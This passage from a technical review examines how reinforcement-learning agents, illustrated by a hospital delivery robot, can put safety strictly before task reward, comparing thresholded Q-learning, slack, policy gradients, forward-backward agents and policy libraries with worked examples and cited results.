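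The expected totals still come close to those under strict priority. At α = 0.0001, the robot makes 10.001 deliveries with harm of 0.00001, which many users would accept. But accepting this means tolerating small harms, which a large safety weight already allows. Randomness adds nothing that strict priority needs, and a user who wanted strict priority would set the length of z to 1 to return to deterministic policies.

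### Comparing candidates on harm first

The test-time search could help in a different way, because its rule for picking one of 1,024 candidates doesn't have to combine harm and task value into a single number. The agent could predict the two separately for each candidate, keep the candidates with the lowest harm, and choose among them by task value. The user would then not need to set a safety weight. Bagatella and colleagues didn't try this, so what follows is an inference from how their search works, with illustrative numbers.

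The first difficulty is that ties would depend more on the estimates than on the policies. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the states a policy visits is a collision. A sample of 1,024 predicted states contains no collision about 36% of the time. Out of 100 equally dangerous policies, around 36 would look safe, and the agent would pick whichever of these was best at deliveries. If only 1 in 100,000 states is a collision, 99% of such policies would look safe and would tie with policies that are harmless. The agent would then choose among them by deliveries, even though strict priority requires it to choose a harmless one.

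If the agent instead computed harm as a weighted average over recorded states, the estimates would almost never tie, so the task would almost never affect which policy it chose. Among equally safe policies, it would choose the one whose harm was most underestimated. With 1,024 such policies and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest estimate will typically be more than 0.006 too low.

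A tolerance for near-ties, like the one in Skalse and colleagues' algorithms, would fix part of this. If no harm estimate is wrong by more than e, keeping every candidate within 2e of the lowest estimate guarantees that the safest one stays in. The agent's final choice can then do at most 4e more harm than the safest candidate, which is 0.008 when e = 0.002. The main attraction is that this bound doesn't depend on how much the task is worth, and no safety weight multiplies the error. However, this method gives a tolerance rather than a strict priority.

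Another weakness is that the candidates may well include no policy that is both very safe and useful. In Bagatella and colleagues' experiments, z had 50 entries, and the closest of 1,024 random directions to any given direction is typically still more than 60 degrees away. A designer could add vectors computed from the weighted reward at several safety weights, so that the search only has to choose among sensible options.

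*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better way to compute those vectors. It starts from the z that regression gives and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, which improved results on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. If the low-reward group contained only unsafe states, their rarity would matter less, because each group has its own term in the calculation. But the method still takes only one reward, so it can supply candidate vectors but can't rank them by priority.

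Some planners that search over action sequences already use thresholded priorities to put safety before reward when they compare candidates. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the planner keeps the candidates with the lowest cost if too few meet a cost limit. Otherwise, it keeps the highest-reward candidates that meet the limit. It then samples new candidates near those it kept and repeats. When there are several limits, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks candidates by the number of limits they break, then by the size of the violations, and only then by reward.

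*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a rule can make an agent stall. The simulated agent has to reach a goal along a lane blocked by a forbidden zone. A planner that put both spatial rules before the task broke neither in 20 runs, but it never reached the goal, because standing still was always permitted. The paper's own planner, TierCEM, filters candidates by one rule at a time in order of priority. It reached the goal in every run once progress towards the goal was ranked above the spatial rules, the reverse of the order a safety-first user wants.

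They also had the planners push a block past an obstacle, first with exact measurements and then with predictions from a learned model. The safety-first planner broke each spatial rule in less than 2% of steps in both cases. It left the block an average of 21 pixels from the goal with exact measurements and 105 pixels with learned predictions. The learned version also used 300 candidates instead of 1,200, so prediction errors may account for only part of the difference.

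## Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

A planner that ranks candidates by priority compares whole sequences of actions. An agent can apply the same priority order at every step if it keeps a separate value function for each objective and never adds them together. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) describes how to learn such value functions. Its example is an ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, and since it can't bear to lose either, it stays where it is and starves. The paper's solution is a threshold. The ass must eat enough to stay alive, with no extra credit for eating more, and among the ways of doing that, it should lose as few plates as possible.

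### Filtering actions by priority

Q-learning is a standard way to learn the values of the best policy by trial and error. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning keeps one estimate Qᵢ for each objective i, numbered by priority, and a threshold τᵢ for every objective except the last. The agent chooses an action in state s as follows:

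- Start with all available actions.
- For each objective with a threshold, in order of priority, compute min(Qᵢ(s,a), τᵢ) for the remaining actions and keep only those with the highest result.
- From what is left, take the action with the highest value for the last objective.

Suppose the hospital robot is at a junction with three possible routes, and its safety threshold is −0.05. Each safety value is the negative of the expected discounted number of collisions.

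| Action | Safety value | Cut off at −0.05 | Delivery value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −0.08 | −0.08 | 10 |
| Side corridor | −0.03 | −0.05 | 6 |
| Back corridor | −0.01 | −0.05 | 5 |

The highest cut-off value is −0.05, so the robot rules out the lobby and keeps both corridors. It then takes the side corridor because it has more deliveries. The back corridor is safer, but the cut-off removes that difference. As with Steady earlier, no safety weight would make the robot choose the side corridor, because the weight would have to be both above 80 and below 50. With a threshold of −0.1, all three actions tie on safety and the robot crosses the lobby. With a threshold of 0, which no action reaches, the cut-off changes nothing and the robot takes the back corridor, as strict priority requires.

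The learning rule has the same structure. If the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward rᵢ and arrives in state s′, it moves Qᵢ(s,a) part of the way towards

min(τᵢ, rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′,a′))

The maximum covers only those actions a′ that the higher objectives have kept in s′. The last objective has no threshold, so its update has no cut-off. If a step with no delivery leads to the junction and γ is 0.9, the delivery value of that step moves towards 0.9 · 6 = 5.4. Gábor and colleagues point out that taking the maximum over all actions would be a mistake. In this example, it would move the value towards 0.9 · 10 = 9, even though the robot isn't going to cross the lobby.

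The researchers tested a strict-priority version on noughts and crosses, where the agent's first priority was to avoid losing and its second was to finish quickly. Against opponents who made some random moves, it avoided defeat in 96% to 100% of the endings it could reach, compared with 74% to 76% for an agent with only the first goal. The two-goal agent also won in fewer moves. But the second goal helped incidentally, because untried moves started with a count of zero steps and so looked quick, which led the agent to try them. When the researchers gave the single-goal agent a standard method of exploration, it did about as well as the two-goal agent.

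### Why the Bellman argument fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which is useful only if the best choice in the next state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A threshold on the total breaks this condition, because a robot that has already used up its allowance of harm ought to be more careful than one that hasn't.

Suppose the robot drives round an endless series of corners. At each one it can go slowly, with no harm, or fast, with 0.04 expected harm and one more delivery. The threshold is −0.05 and γ is 0.9. The true safety value of going fast is −0.04, because the safety value function assumes that the robot will go slowly at every later corner. This is above the threshold at every corner, so the robot always goes fast. Its total discounted harm is 0.04 · 10 = 0.4, eight times what the threshold was meant to allow. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective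 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies chosen this way can be arbitrarily bad, and consider the method suitable only for problems that tolerate small local mistakes.

Gábor and colleagues' update makes the opposite error in this example, because it cuts off the value of the next state too. The next corner then has a safety value of −0.05 instead of 0, so going fast gets −0.04 + 0.9 · (−0.05) = −0.085. The robot never goes fast, although a single fast corner would be within the limit. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off values are only lower bounds on the real ones, so a policy whose lower bound reaches the threshold does meet it, but the method may miss the best policy.

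The rule above also differs from a limit on expected total harm when outcomes depend on chance, because it applies the full limit in every situation without weighting by how likely that situation is. Suppose the lift breaks down on one day in ten, and the robot must then either wait or use a crowded route with 0.2 expected harm. Ignoring discounting, using the crowded route on those days adds only 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 to the expected harm measured from the start of the day, which is within a limit of 0.05. But a robot that applies the threshold in each state waits when the lift is broken, because 0.2 exceeds the limit.

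Strict priorities are easier to handle than thresholds, but the ordinary Bellman equation still fails for the lower objective, as Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) show in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*. If one action has values of 2 for the higher objective and 3 for the lower, and another has 1 and 4, strict priority chooses the first action. The state's value for the lower objective is therefore 3, but the ordinary equation gives 4 because it takes the maximum over all actions. In a finite environment with discounting, it is enough to take the maximum over only the actions that the higher objective allows. This doesn't fix thresholds, because the agent still has no record of how much of its allowance it has used.

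### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu describe when the method works and when it fails. They report that Vamplew and co-authors found in 2011 that it clearly beat weighted sums when most of the good policies lay on concave parts of the boundary, where no weights can select them. Weighted sums did better when rewards also arrived along the way instead of only at the end, because thresholded Q-learning can't take account of rewards it has already received. Harm usually occurs along the way too, since a robot can hit someone at any point.

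The paper's example is a small maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach the goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad square, while a detour of four moves avoids it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the value of an action is 0.9 to the power of the number of moves still needed after it. At the start, the direct move has a value of 0.9 and the first move of the detour has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729.

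With a threshold above 0.729, the agent rejects the detour and crosses the bad square. With a threshold of 0.729 or less, it can take the detour, but pushing against a wall is also acceptable at every later square. After the first move of the detour, pushing against the wall leaves the agent three moves from the goal, and the value of that action is again 0.729. The agent could do this forever without touching a bad square, so neither objective requires it to continue towards the goal.

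A common alternative to a fixed threshold is slack, which allows every action whose value is within a set distance of the best one in that state, but it doesn't help here. The detour requires slack of at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. On the last square before the goal, the right move is worth 1 and bumping into the wall is worth 0.9, so the slack must be below 0.1 to make the agent finish. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than usual values.

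They suspect that nobody had noticed this failure because earlier tests used saving time as the second objective, which gives the agent a reason to finish. Even then, the method can miss sensible policies. In a longer maze with four rows of bad squares, two rows have a penalty of 5 and two have a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A user might want the agent to go around the two worst rows and cross the others. But a fixed threshold low enough to allow a detour at the first row also allows one at every later row, since values rise as the agent approaches the goal. Slack has the reverse problem, since enough slack to allow a detour at the last row also allows one at every earlier row.

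Tercan and Prabhu tried having the agent learn from its actual next action instead of the best allowed one, which might have removed the false optimism, but the policy never stopped oscillating.

### Following gradients instead of values

Tercan and Prabhu address this by adjusting the policy directly with a policy-gradient method. Such a method treats the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, estimates how a small change to each would affect the total reward, and takes a small step in the direction of steepest improvement, called the gradient. The total runs from the start of the episode, so it includes reward the agent has already received. The method also needs no Bellman equation for thresholds.

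Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. When all the thresholds are met, it improves the last objective. If a step would harm a more important objective, the algorithm changes the step's direction. For example, if a policy has two adjustable numbers, a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a delivery gradient of (−1, 1), a step along the delivery gradient would reduce safety. The nearest direction that leaves safety unchanged is (0, 1), but this holds only for infinitely small steps, because the safety value may curve downwards on either side. The algorithm therefore requires the angle between the step and the safety gradient to be at least Δ less than 90°. With Δ = 2°, the step becomes about (0.034, 0.96), which slightly improves safety and still increases deliveries. If no direction meets this requirement for every more important objective,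 the algorithm stops.

When the objectives are smooth and concave, with a single peak, small enough steps provably improve the current objective without lowering any more important one, until no such improvement is possible. The value of a neural-network policy is rarely concave, so for most agents the proof helps explain the algorithm's design but doesn't guarantee this result. An optional setting lets the algorithm give up some safety when safety is comfortably above its threshold.

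The experiments are small. When avoiding bad squares came first and saving time second, 7 of 10 training runs found policies that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad squares second, the case where thresholded Q-learning gets stuck, 4 of 10 did. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit at the end of a branching tree, given an order of importance for six nutrients. The algorithm found it with a suitable Δ, but thresholded Q-learning and a version of the algorithm that used a right angle both failed. So the method can solve problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but it often fails even in a simple maze, and the choice of Δ matters a lot. Tercan and Prabhu expect that more stable policy-gradient algorithms would help. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses projected policy gradients for strict priorities.

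### A car with ranked objectives

In 2018, Li and Czarnecki extended thresholded Q-learning to neural networks, using a simulated car that had to cross a busy junction. The car had four objectives, in order of priority: make no impossible lane changes, avoid collisions, obey traffic rules, and drive fast but comfortably. Fixed rules handled the first and last, and the agent learned the other two. For collision avoidance, it received a reward of −1 when it collided, or when it was less than three seconds from a collision and getting closer.

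They found that cut-off values work badly with neural networks. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −0.1, and the threshold is −0.05. The average is −0.05, so the action is acceptable. But a network learns from one outcome at a time, so the algorithm cuts off each value before averaging. This lowers the 0 to −0.05, which makes the average (−0.05 − 0.1)/2 = −0.075, and the agent rejects the action.

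Small errors cause the same problem. With a threshold of −0.2 and γ = 0.99, a safe action leading to a safe state gets 0.99 · (−0.2) = −0.198, which the cut-off correctly lowers to −0.2. If the network underestimates the next state's value by just over 0.002, the result falls below −0.2 and the safe action looks unsafe. This margin shrinks as γ approaches 1.

So Li and Czarnecki learned the values without a cut-off and used slack to choose actions. They set the slack to 0.2 during training and adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing. Each objective then falls short of the best value its higher priorities allow by at most the slack divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.2/0.1 = 2, the penalty for two immediate collisions, so the guarantee is weak at this setting.

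They compared this agent with one that maximised a weighted sum of the same rewards. A third agent had ranked objectives and a separate safety value for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles, and used the lowest of these values for each action. The table gives violation rates over 1,000 random episodes.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
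| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The ranked agent without per-vehicle values is the fairer comparison with the weighted agent, and it had about a third as many collisions. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much improvement. They accept that good weights might exist but would be hard to find, since each attempt requires retraining. At one stage the weighted agent reduced its collisions by stopping abruptly in the middle of the road until the traffic had cleared. The best agent had collisions in 3.5% of episodes on a roundabout it had never seen. That rate is still far too high for a real car, so this is evidence that ranking helps learning, not that it makes an agent safe.

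### What slack guarantees

Skalse and colleagues analysed the version that allows some slack in strict priorities. The agent applies this slack, a small tolerance τ, to each objective in turn. Setting τ = 0 gives Gábor and colleagues' method without thresholds.

They prove that the agent converges to the policy that strict priority calls for under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
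- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent discounts every reward, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state.

Skalse and colleagues call the last condition quite strong, because nobody can generally know that difference in advance. As printed, the condition also excludes exact ties, since a tie would make the smallest difference zero and no tolerance would qualify. It makes sense only if tied pairs are left out of the minimum. Choosing the tolerance is then similar to choosing a large safety weight, where the user had to know the smallest difference in harm that matters. Unlike the weight, the tolerance doesn't depend on how many deliveries the task can offer, which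 is an important advantage.

For any other tolerance, they prove that the final policy's safety is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. τ is divided by 1 − γ because the agent may use the tolerance again at every step. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the robot may do up to 0.01 more harm than the safest policy. The same limit applies to the shortfall in deliveries, but a third objective has no such guarantee. Tercan and Prabhu add that the very small tolerances in this work confine it to strict priorities, so it doesn't help a user who wants a threshold.

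Skalse and colleagues also describe policy-gradient versions, in which the agent learns to maximise safety. It also learns, more slowly, to maximise deliveries, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps safety close to the best level found so far. This works like a harm limit that the agent learns during training.

They tested three of their algorithms in three simulated environments, with ten training runs each. LDQN filters actions by value, while LA2C and LPPO are policy-gradient methods. The baselines were RCPO, which maximises reward under a limit on expected cost, AproPO, which aims to keep reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC, which limits the probability of a high cost.

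In the first environment, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC became fairly safe. Among the safe ones, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly as much as agents that ignored safety. LA2C and LPPO reduced costs more but earned less. The second environment is a large grid with unsafe squares, where 10% of moves go in a random direction. LDQN was the safest there but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned more than either.

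The third environment was a junction with dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm, including the baselines, collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but they still learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve its main objective at least improves the next one. This might not suit a hospital, where a robot that hasn't learned to avoid people shouldn't concentrate on making deliveries. A harm limit would at least have shown that the robot was causing more harm than permitted. The guarantees also cover only the final policy, so the agent can do harm while it learns.

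### How fast such an agent can learn

A proof of convergence doesn't say how long learning takes. Xue and colleagues bound the agent's regret, which is the total by which it falls short of the best strict-priority policy over K episodes, counted separately for each objective. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound for objective i is

(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) · √(d²H⁴K)

Here d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode. The factor in brackets is 1 for safety and 1 + λ for deliveries. Because the bound grows with the square root of K, the limit it places on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

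One of the bound's two main assumptions is that the environment is linear, meaning that the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features known in advance. Any finite environment qualifies if each state-action pair has its own feature, but d is then very large. If the weighted sums are off by up to ε, the regret gains an extra term that includes εdH²K. That term grows in proportion to K, so more practice doesn't remove it.

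The other assumption is that an action can gain at most λ on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one, and the algorithm needs λ as an input. A user would need to know almost the same thing to set a large enough safety weight. In the example where route B offered 50 more deliveries than route A for 0.01 more harm, λ would have to be at least 5,000. The bound on the shortfall in deliveries is then 5,001 times the bound for safety, and shrinking it to the same size would take about 25 million times as many episodes. For the robot that can choose any speed, no finite λ exists. When there are two objectives and the assumption holds for the best policy's own values, a weighted sum with any safety weight above λ has the same best policy. A large weight would therefore also work in these cases, but the algorithm can learn safety at a rate that doesn't depend on λ.

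Xue and colleagues also show how filtering can discard the right action. Suppose three actions have values of (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1) for three objectives. Under strict priority, the first is best. An agent that is still unsure of its estimates drops the second action, because 1 is far below 5 on the first objective, but keeps the third, because 4 is close to 5. It then drops the first action, because 5 is far below 10 on the second objective, and is left with the third action, which has a value of only 1 on the third objective. Their algorithm avoids this by widening the tolerance for lower objectives by an amount that depends on λ. It starts with wide tolerances, tries the actions it knows least about, and halves the tolerances as its estimates improve. The results are theoretical, with no experiments.

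### A priority order known during training

All these agents learn with the rewards and their order already in place. In thresholded Q-learning, the safety filter determines which next actions count towards the delivery value, so changing the safety threshold makes the learned delivery values out of date. Changing the slack has the same effect. The policy-gradient methods store the priority in the policy. Xue and colleagues' agent observes every reward, in a fixed order, from the first episode.

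Li and Czarnecki mention that an agent with separate objectives can reuse some of them when the task changes. This is simplest for the objective at the top of the order, because its value function doesn't depend on the others. An agent that keeps its safety rule but gets a new delivery task would still have to learn new delivery values under that rule. Values learned without the rule would count deliveries that the agent could make only by breaking the rule later.

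*gTLO* (2022) relaxes part of this restriction by combining thresholded ordering with training for many different preferences, for cases where the user's preference isn't known during training. But such an agent learns from a separate reward for each objective, so someone must still define the rewards for harm and deliveries before training starts. An agent in reward-free pretraining doesn't have these rewards.

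## The extra value functions a pretrained agent would need

Once its user defines rewards for harm and deliveries, a forward-backward agent can estimate a safety value and a delivery value for every action without having seen those rewards in training. It could then filter actions by safety and choose among the remaining ones by delivery value, as thresholded Q-learning does, but the delivery values it has learned are the wrong ones for this purpose. The example and three designs below are derived from how these agents work and are not published results, although published work supports parts of them.

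### Two turns and three delivery values

Suppose the robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a busy ward, where it can either make 100 deliveries with an expected harm of 0.1 or wait and harm nobody. If it turns right, it reaches a storeroom, where it can either make 10 deliveries or wait, both without harm. Safety takes strict priority over deliveries. We ignore discounting for now because it doesn't affect the argument.

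Both turns have a minimum harm of zero because the robot can always wait. The safety filter therefore keeps both, and the robot chooses between them by delivery value. It could use any of three delivery values.

| Delivery value | Left | Right | Turn | Deliveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for deliveries alone | 100 | 10 | Left | 0 |
| Under the pretrained safety policy | 0 | 0 or 10 | Right, or either | 10, or possibly 0 |
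| Restricted | 0 | 10 | Right | 10 |

The first is the ordinary pretrained value. It scores turning left at 100 because it is computed for a policy that would make the deliveries in the ward. The robot turns left and applies the safety filter again in the ward, where the filter allows only waiting. The robot harms nobody but makes no deliveries, when it could have made 10 safely in the storeroom. It would have made the same choice if the storeroom had offered 99.

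The agent can also calculate how many deliveries it would make under its safety policy, as F(s,a,z) · z′, where z is the safety vector and z′ the task vector. This correctly gives 0 for the left turn. On the right, however, delivering and waiting are equally safe, so the safety reward doesn't determine which one the policy does. If it waits, both turns have a value of 0 and the robot may choose either. A policy that breaks ties at random would give the right turn a value of 5, which is enough for the robot to choose it. But if the storeroom had ten shelves, only one of which held the parcels, random choice would give it a value of 1. If a third turn led to 3 certain deliveries, the robot would take that turn and make 3 deliveries when it could have made 10.

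The restricted value function gives the best task value obtainable when all later actions must also respect the higher priority. It satisfies

Q_R(s,a) = E[r + γ · max Q_R(s′,a′)]

where the maximum covers only the safest actions in s′. This is the equation behind Skalse and colleagues' learning rule, without the tolerance. In the ward, the only action that counts is waiting, so left is worth 0 and right is worth 10.

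A large safety weight can produce the same values. With a weight of M, left scores the larger of 100 − 0.1M and 0, while right scores 10. An M above 900 makes the robot turn right. If M is above 1,000, the weighted policy waits in the ward, and its expected deliveries equal the restricted values. The same works in any finite environment with discounting if M is large enough and F is exact. A forward-backward agent can therefore represent restricted values, but the user has to know M to find them, and M multiplies every error in estimated harm. When the robot can choose any speed, no M is large enough. A separate restricted value function avoids these problems because it never puts harm and deliveries on one scale. Among all the possible speeds, it keeps only the crawl.

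Planning ahead would also show that the ward offers nothing. Looking one extra step ahead is enough in this example, but longer routes need more. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from zero-shot reinforcement learning because planning creates behaviour that the agent hasn't learned. The agent therefore has to learn restricted values in advance, or find a substitute for them among the policies it has.

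| Design | What the agent must learn | What the user can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule fixed in advance | Safety values and a second forward-backward pair | The task |
| One network for every rule | A version of F with 2d + 1 task inputs instead of d | The safety rule, the threshold and the task |
| Library of policies | Successor features for each stored policy | The safety rule and the task, as far as the library supports them |

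### Fixing the safety rule before pretraining

If the hospital knows its safety rule in advance, the agent can first learn the minimum harm that can follow each action. In every state, it keeps only the actions where this minimum is lowest. It then trains a second forward-backward pair, F_R and B_R, in which the policy labeled z takes the remaining action with the largest F_R(s,a,z) · z.

Touati and Ollivier's optimality argument still applies, because removing actions from a Markov decision process leaves another Markov decision process. With exact maps, the agent can turn any task reward into a vector z and get the best policy that uses only the remaining actions. In a finite environment with discounting, the policies that use only these actions are those safest from every state. The second pair therefore gives the restricted values directly, and the robot turns right.

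Training changes in only one place. For each recorded transition, a forward-backward agent considers which action its policy would take next, and that action now has to come from the smaller set. The agent can use the same recorded data for both pairs. The second pair might need fewer numbers in z. In a building with 1,000 states, z would need 2,000 numbers instead of 4,000 to be exact for all rewards if the filter kept an average of two of the four actions per state.

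A forward-backward agent has already been trained within a limited set of actions. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes BREEZE, an agent that restricts its policy learning to actions in the recorded data, because unreliable estimates for unfamiliar actions had sometimes distorted what earlier agents learned. BREEZE had the best or nearly the best results on two collections of simulated tasks. This is evidence that such training is feasible, but it doesn't show that the training makes an agent safe, because the limits came from the data rather than from a safety rule.

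The drawback is that a new safety rule requires a new second pair. Mistakes in the safety values are also permanent. If the robot overestimates the harm of delivering in the storeroom by 0.001, a strict filter removes that action before the second pair trains, and no task vector can restore it. A small tolerance would keep the action, but the robot could then cause that much extra harm at every step.

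### One network for every safety rule

If the safety rule is to be chosen after pretraining, F has to depend on the rule as well as the task. In addition to the state and action, it would take a safety vector, a threshold and a task vector. These three inputs contain 2d + 1 numbers, compared with d for the task vector alone, so 101 instead of 50 when d is 50. The ordinary forward-backward pair can still supply the safety values that determine which actions the rule allows. During pretraining, the agent would draw all three inputs at random and learn the best policy for each combination.

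The extra inputs add little computation, but the agent has to train on far more combinations. Suppose 1,000 task vectors represent the possible tasks well enough. With 1,000 safety vectors and 10 thresholds, there are 10 million combinations. A network can generalise between neighbouring combinations, so it doesn't need to train on them all, but restricted values can change abruptly. For example, going left might be worth 100 if the threshold allows 0.1 harm, but 0 if it allows 0.099. A network that smooths over this jump might estimate 50 for both thresholds, which would send the robot left in either case.

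*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) implements the safety half of this design in robotics. A user shows the robot an image of what it must avoid, such as objects in a part of the table that should stay clear. The robot first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action. It then uses those predictions to train a safety value function, treating any recorded image as something a user might later forbid. This function measures the closest the robot will come to the forbidden image if it does its best to stay away. At run time, a separate task policy proposes each action, and a safety policy takes over if the predicted safety value is too low.

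Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a real robot arm that swept objects across a table. For a given constraint, the adaptable filter did about as well as one trained for that constraint alone. So conditioning a safety value function on the rule can work, at least for images the world model can represent. The paper includes a statistical method for deciding how similar two images must be to count as the same failure, but that method's guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not the learned value function.

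The evidence is more mixed when constraints are given in words instead of images. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a safety value function that takes a written constraint and the robot's observations as input. When an action looks unsafe, the filter samples alternatives and picks the safe one closest to the original. In simulations of picking up objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filters reduced violations but transferred only partly to constraints that weren't in their training. Tabbara and colleagues point out that training a separate filter for each constraint would avoid some of the difficulty, but every new constraint would then need its own filter.

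In both methods the task policy stays separate, so the robot can still fail as in the two-turn example. The delivery policy turns left at the junction. The filter allows the turn because the robot can still wait in the ward, but then blocks every delivery once the robot arrives. Picking the safe action closest to the proposed one doesn't help, since the robot made its mistake at the junction, where both turns were safe. To avoid that mistake, the agent needs delivery values that account for the filter.

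Other researchers train a single policy for many harm budgets. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent on recorded runs to produce actions that match a requested reward and level of harm. The results can differ from the request, so the method adds a penalty for harm during training, much like a Lagrange multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* lets both the task and the budget vary, but its agent improves at a new task by trying it over several episodes, which a pretrained agent can't do if it must act well immediately.

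*CORMA* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more inputs are enough. It tested policies on combinations of safety budgets that were absent from training. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, earned high rewards when given the budgets directly, but didn't reliably stay within them. A variant with an extra component for choosing a suitable reward target stayed within every budget on one task, with its worst cost at 99% of the limit, but didn't do so consistently across tasks. All these methods learn policies for combinations of reward and cost, rather than restricted values for arbitrary task and safety vectors.

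### Choosing from a library of policies

The agent can avoid learning new value functions if it keeps a library of policies with their successor features. As in Feng and colleagues' method, the user's weights convert the successor features into a safety value and a task value for each stored policy and action. In each state, the agent ranks the policy-action pairs by safety value, then by task value, and takes the action from the top pair. A forward-backward agent already has such a library, because every z labels a policy and F gives that policy's value under any reward. The agent can switch policies at every step, whereas in Bagatella and colleagues' search over 1,024 candidates, it picks one policy for the whole run.

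For a single reward, this method is called generalized policy improvement. It is the source of Barreto and colleagues' guarantee that the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. (Di Ventura and colleagues print this as strictly better, which can't hold if the library already contains the best policy.) The guarantee carries over to strict priorities if the values are exact and the agent discounts future rewards. The proof has three steps:

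- Suppose the agent chooses its next action from the best pair and follows the corresponding stored policy from then on. The result is at least as good as following any one stored policy throughout, because each stored policy's own next action was among the options.
- Averaging over chance outcomes preserves this ranking. If one option is at least as good as another in every outcome, its average safety is at least as high. If the averages are equal, the two must be equally safe in every possible outcome, so the first option also has at least as many deliveries in each.
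- Repeating the argument for two steps, three steps and so on never lowers safety. If safety stays the same throughout, deliveries never fall either. The values converge to those of the combined policy, which is therefore at least as good as every stored policy.

Suppose the library holds two policies for the junction. Greedy makes every delivery it can, whatever the harm, and Idle makes none. Each pair below gives safety first and deliveries second, for a robot that makes the turn and then follows the stored policy.

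| Stored policy | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | (−0.1, 100) | (0, 10) |
| Idle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The best pair for left is (0, 0) and the best for right is (0, 10), so the robot turns right and makes 10 safe deliveries. Neither stored policy would have done this from the junction. The agent has to compare whole pairs. If it took the best safety value and the best delivery value for each turn separately, left would get (0, 100), with the 0 from Idle and the 100 from Greedy. The robot would then turn left, even though no policy can achieve both values.

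The guarantee can also be nearly useless. Suppose the only way out of the storeroom leads through a second busy ward, with another 100 deliveries and 0.1 harm. After a right turn, Greedy's values are (−0.1, 110) and Idle's are (0, 0). The best pair after either turn is now (0, 0), so the robot may turn left and miss 10 safe deliveries on the right. The result is still no worse than either stored policy, but the robot can miss those deliveries because no policy in the library delivers in the storeroom and then waits in the ward.

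Adding policies for several safety weights would help. With a weight of 2,000, the best policy waits in both wards and delivers in the storeroom, which supplies the missing pair. The user wouldn't need to know in advance which weight is large enough, because the agent compares harm first and picks the safest policy the weights produced. For the robot that can choose any speed, however, every finite weight still gives a policy with some harm.

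Small errors are a bigger problem. If the robot estimates harm as 0.001 for the right turn and 0 for the left, it turns left and loses all 10 deliveries. Di Ventura and colleagues' bound for a library splits the shortfall into three parts, from missing policies, rewards that don't fit the features, and errors in the learned successor features. For a single reward, smaller errors in the successor features mean a smaller possible shortfall. No such bound can hold for deliveries under a strict priority, because an arbitrarily small error in estimated harm can make the robot lose every delivery.

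A tolerance for near-ties can bring back the original mistake. Suppose a left turn leads to the ward only half the time and otherwise to an empty corridor, so Greedy's pair for left is (−0.05, 50). With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot accepts this and turns left. If it reaches the ward, it waits, because delivering has a harm of 0.1, which exceeds the tolerance. It makes no deliveries either way, even though the values at the junction were exact.

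One advantage of the library for pretraining is that the agent can learn a fixed policy's successor features without any rewards, while forward-backward agents and universal successor features train on random rewards. But the agent has to search the library whenever it acts. With 1,000 policies and four actions, it compares 4,000 policy-action pairs at every step. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose computation doesn't grow with the number of policies, and leave open how large a search still counts. They also compared the methods' errors in a simulated building with four rooms and 104 positions, small enough to calculate everything exactly. The methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in the sources of those errors.

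### Why a harm limit needs a running budget

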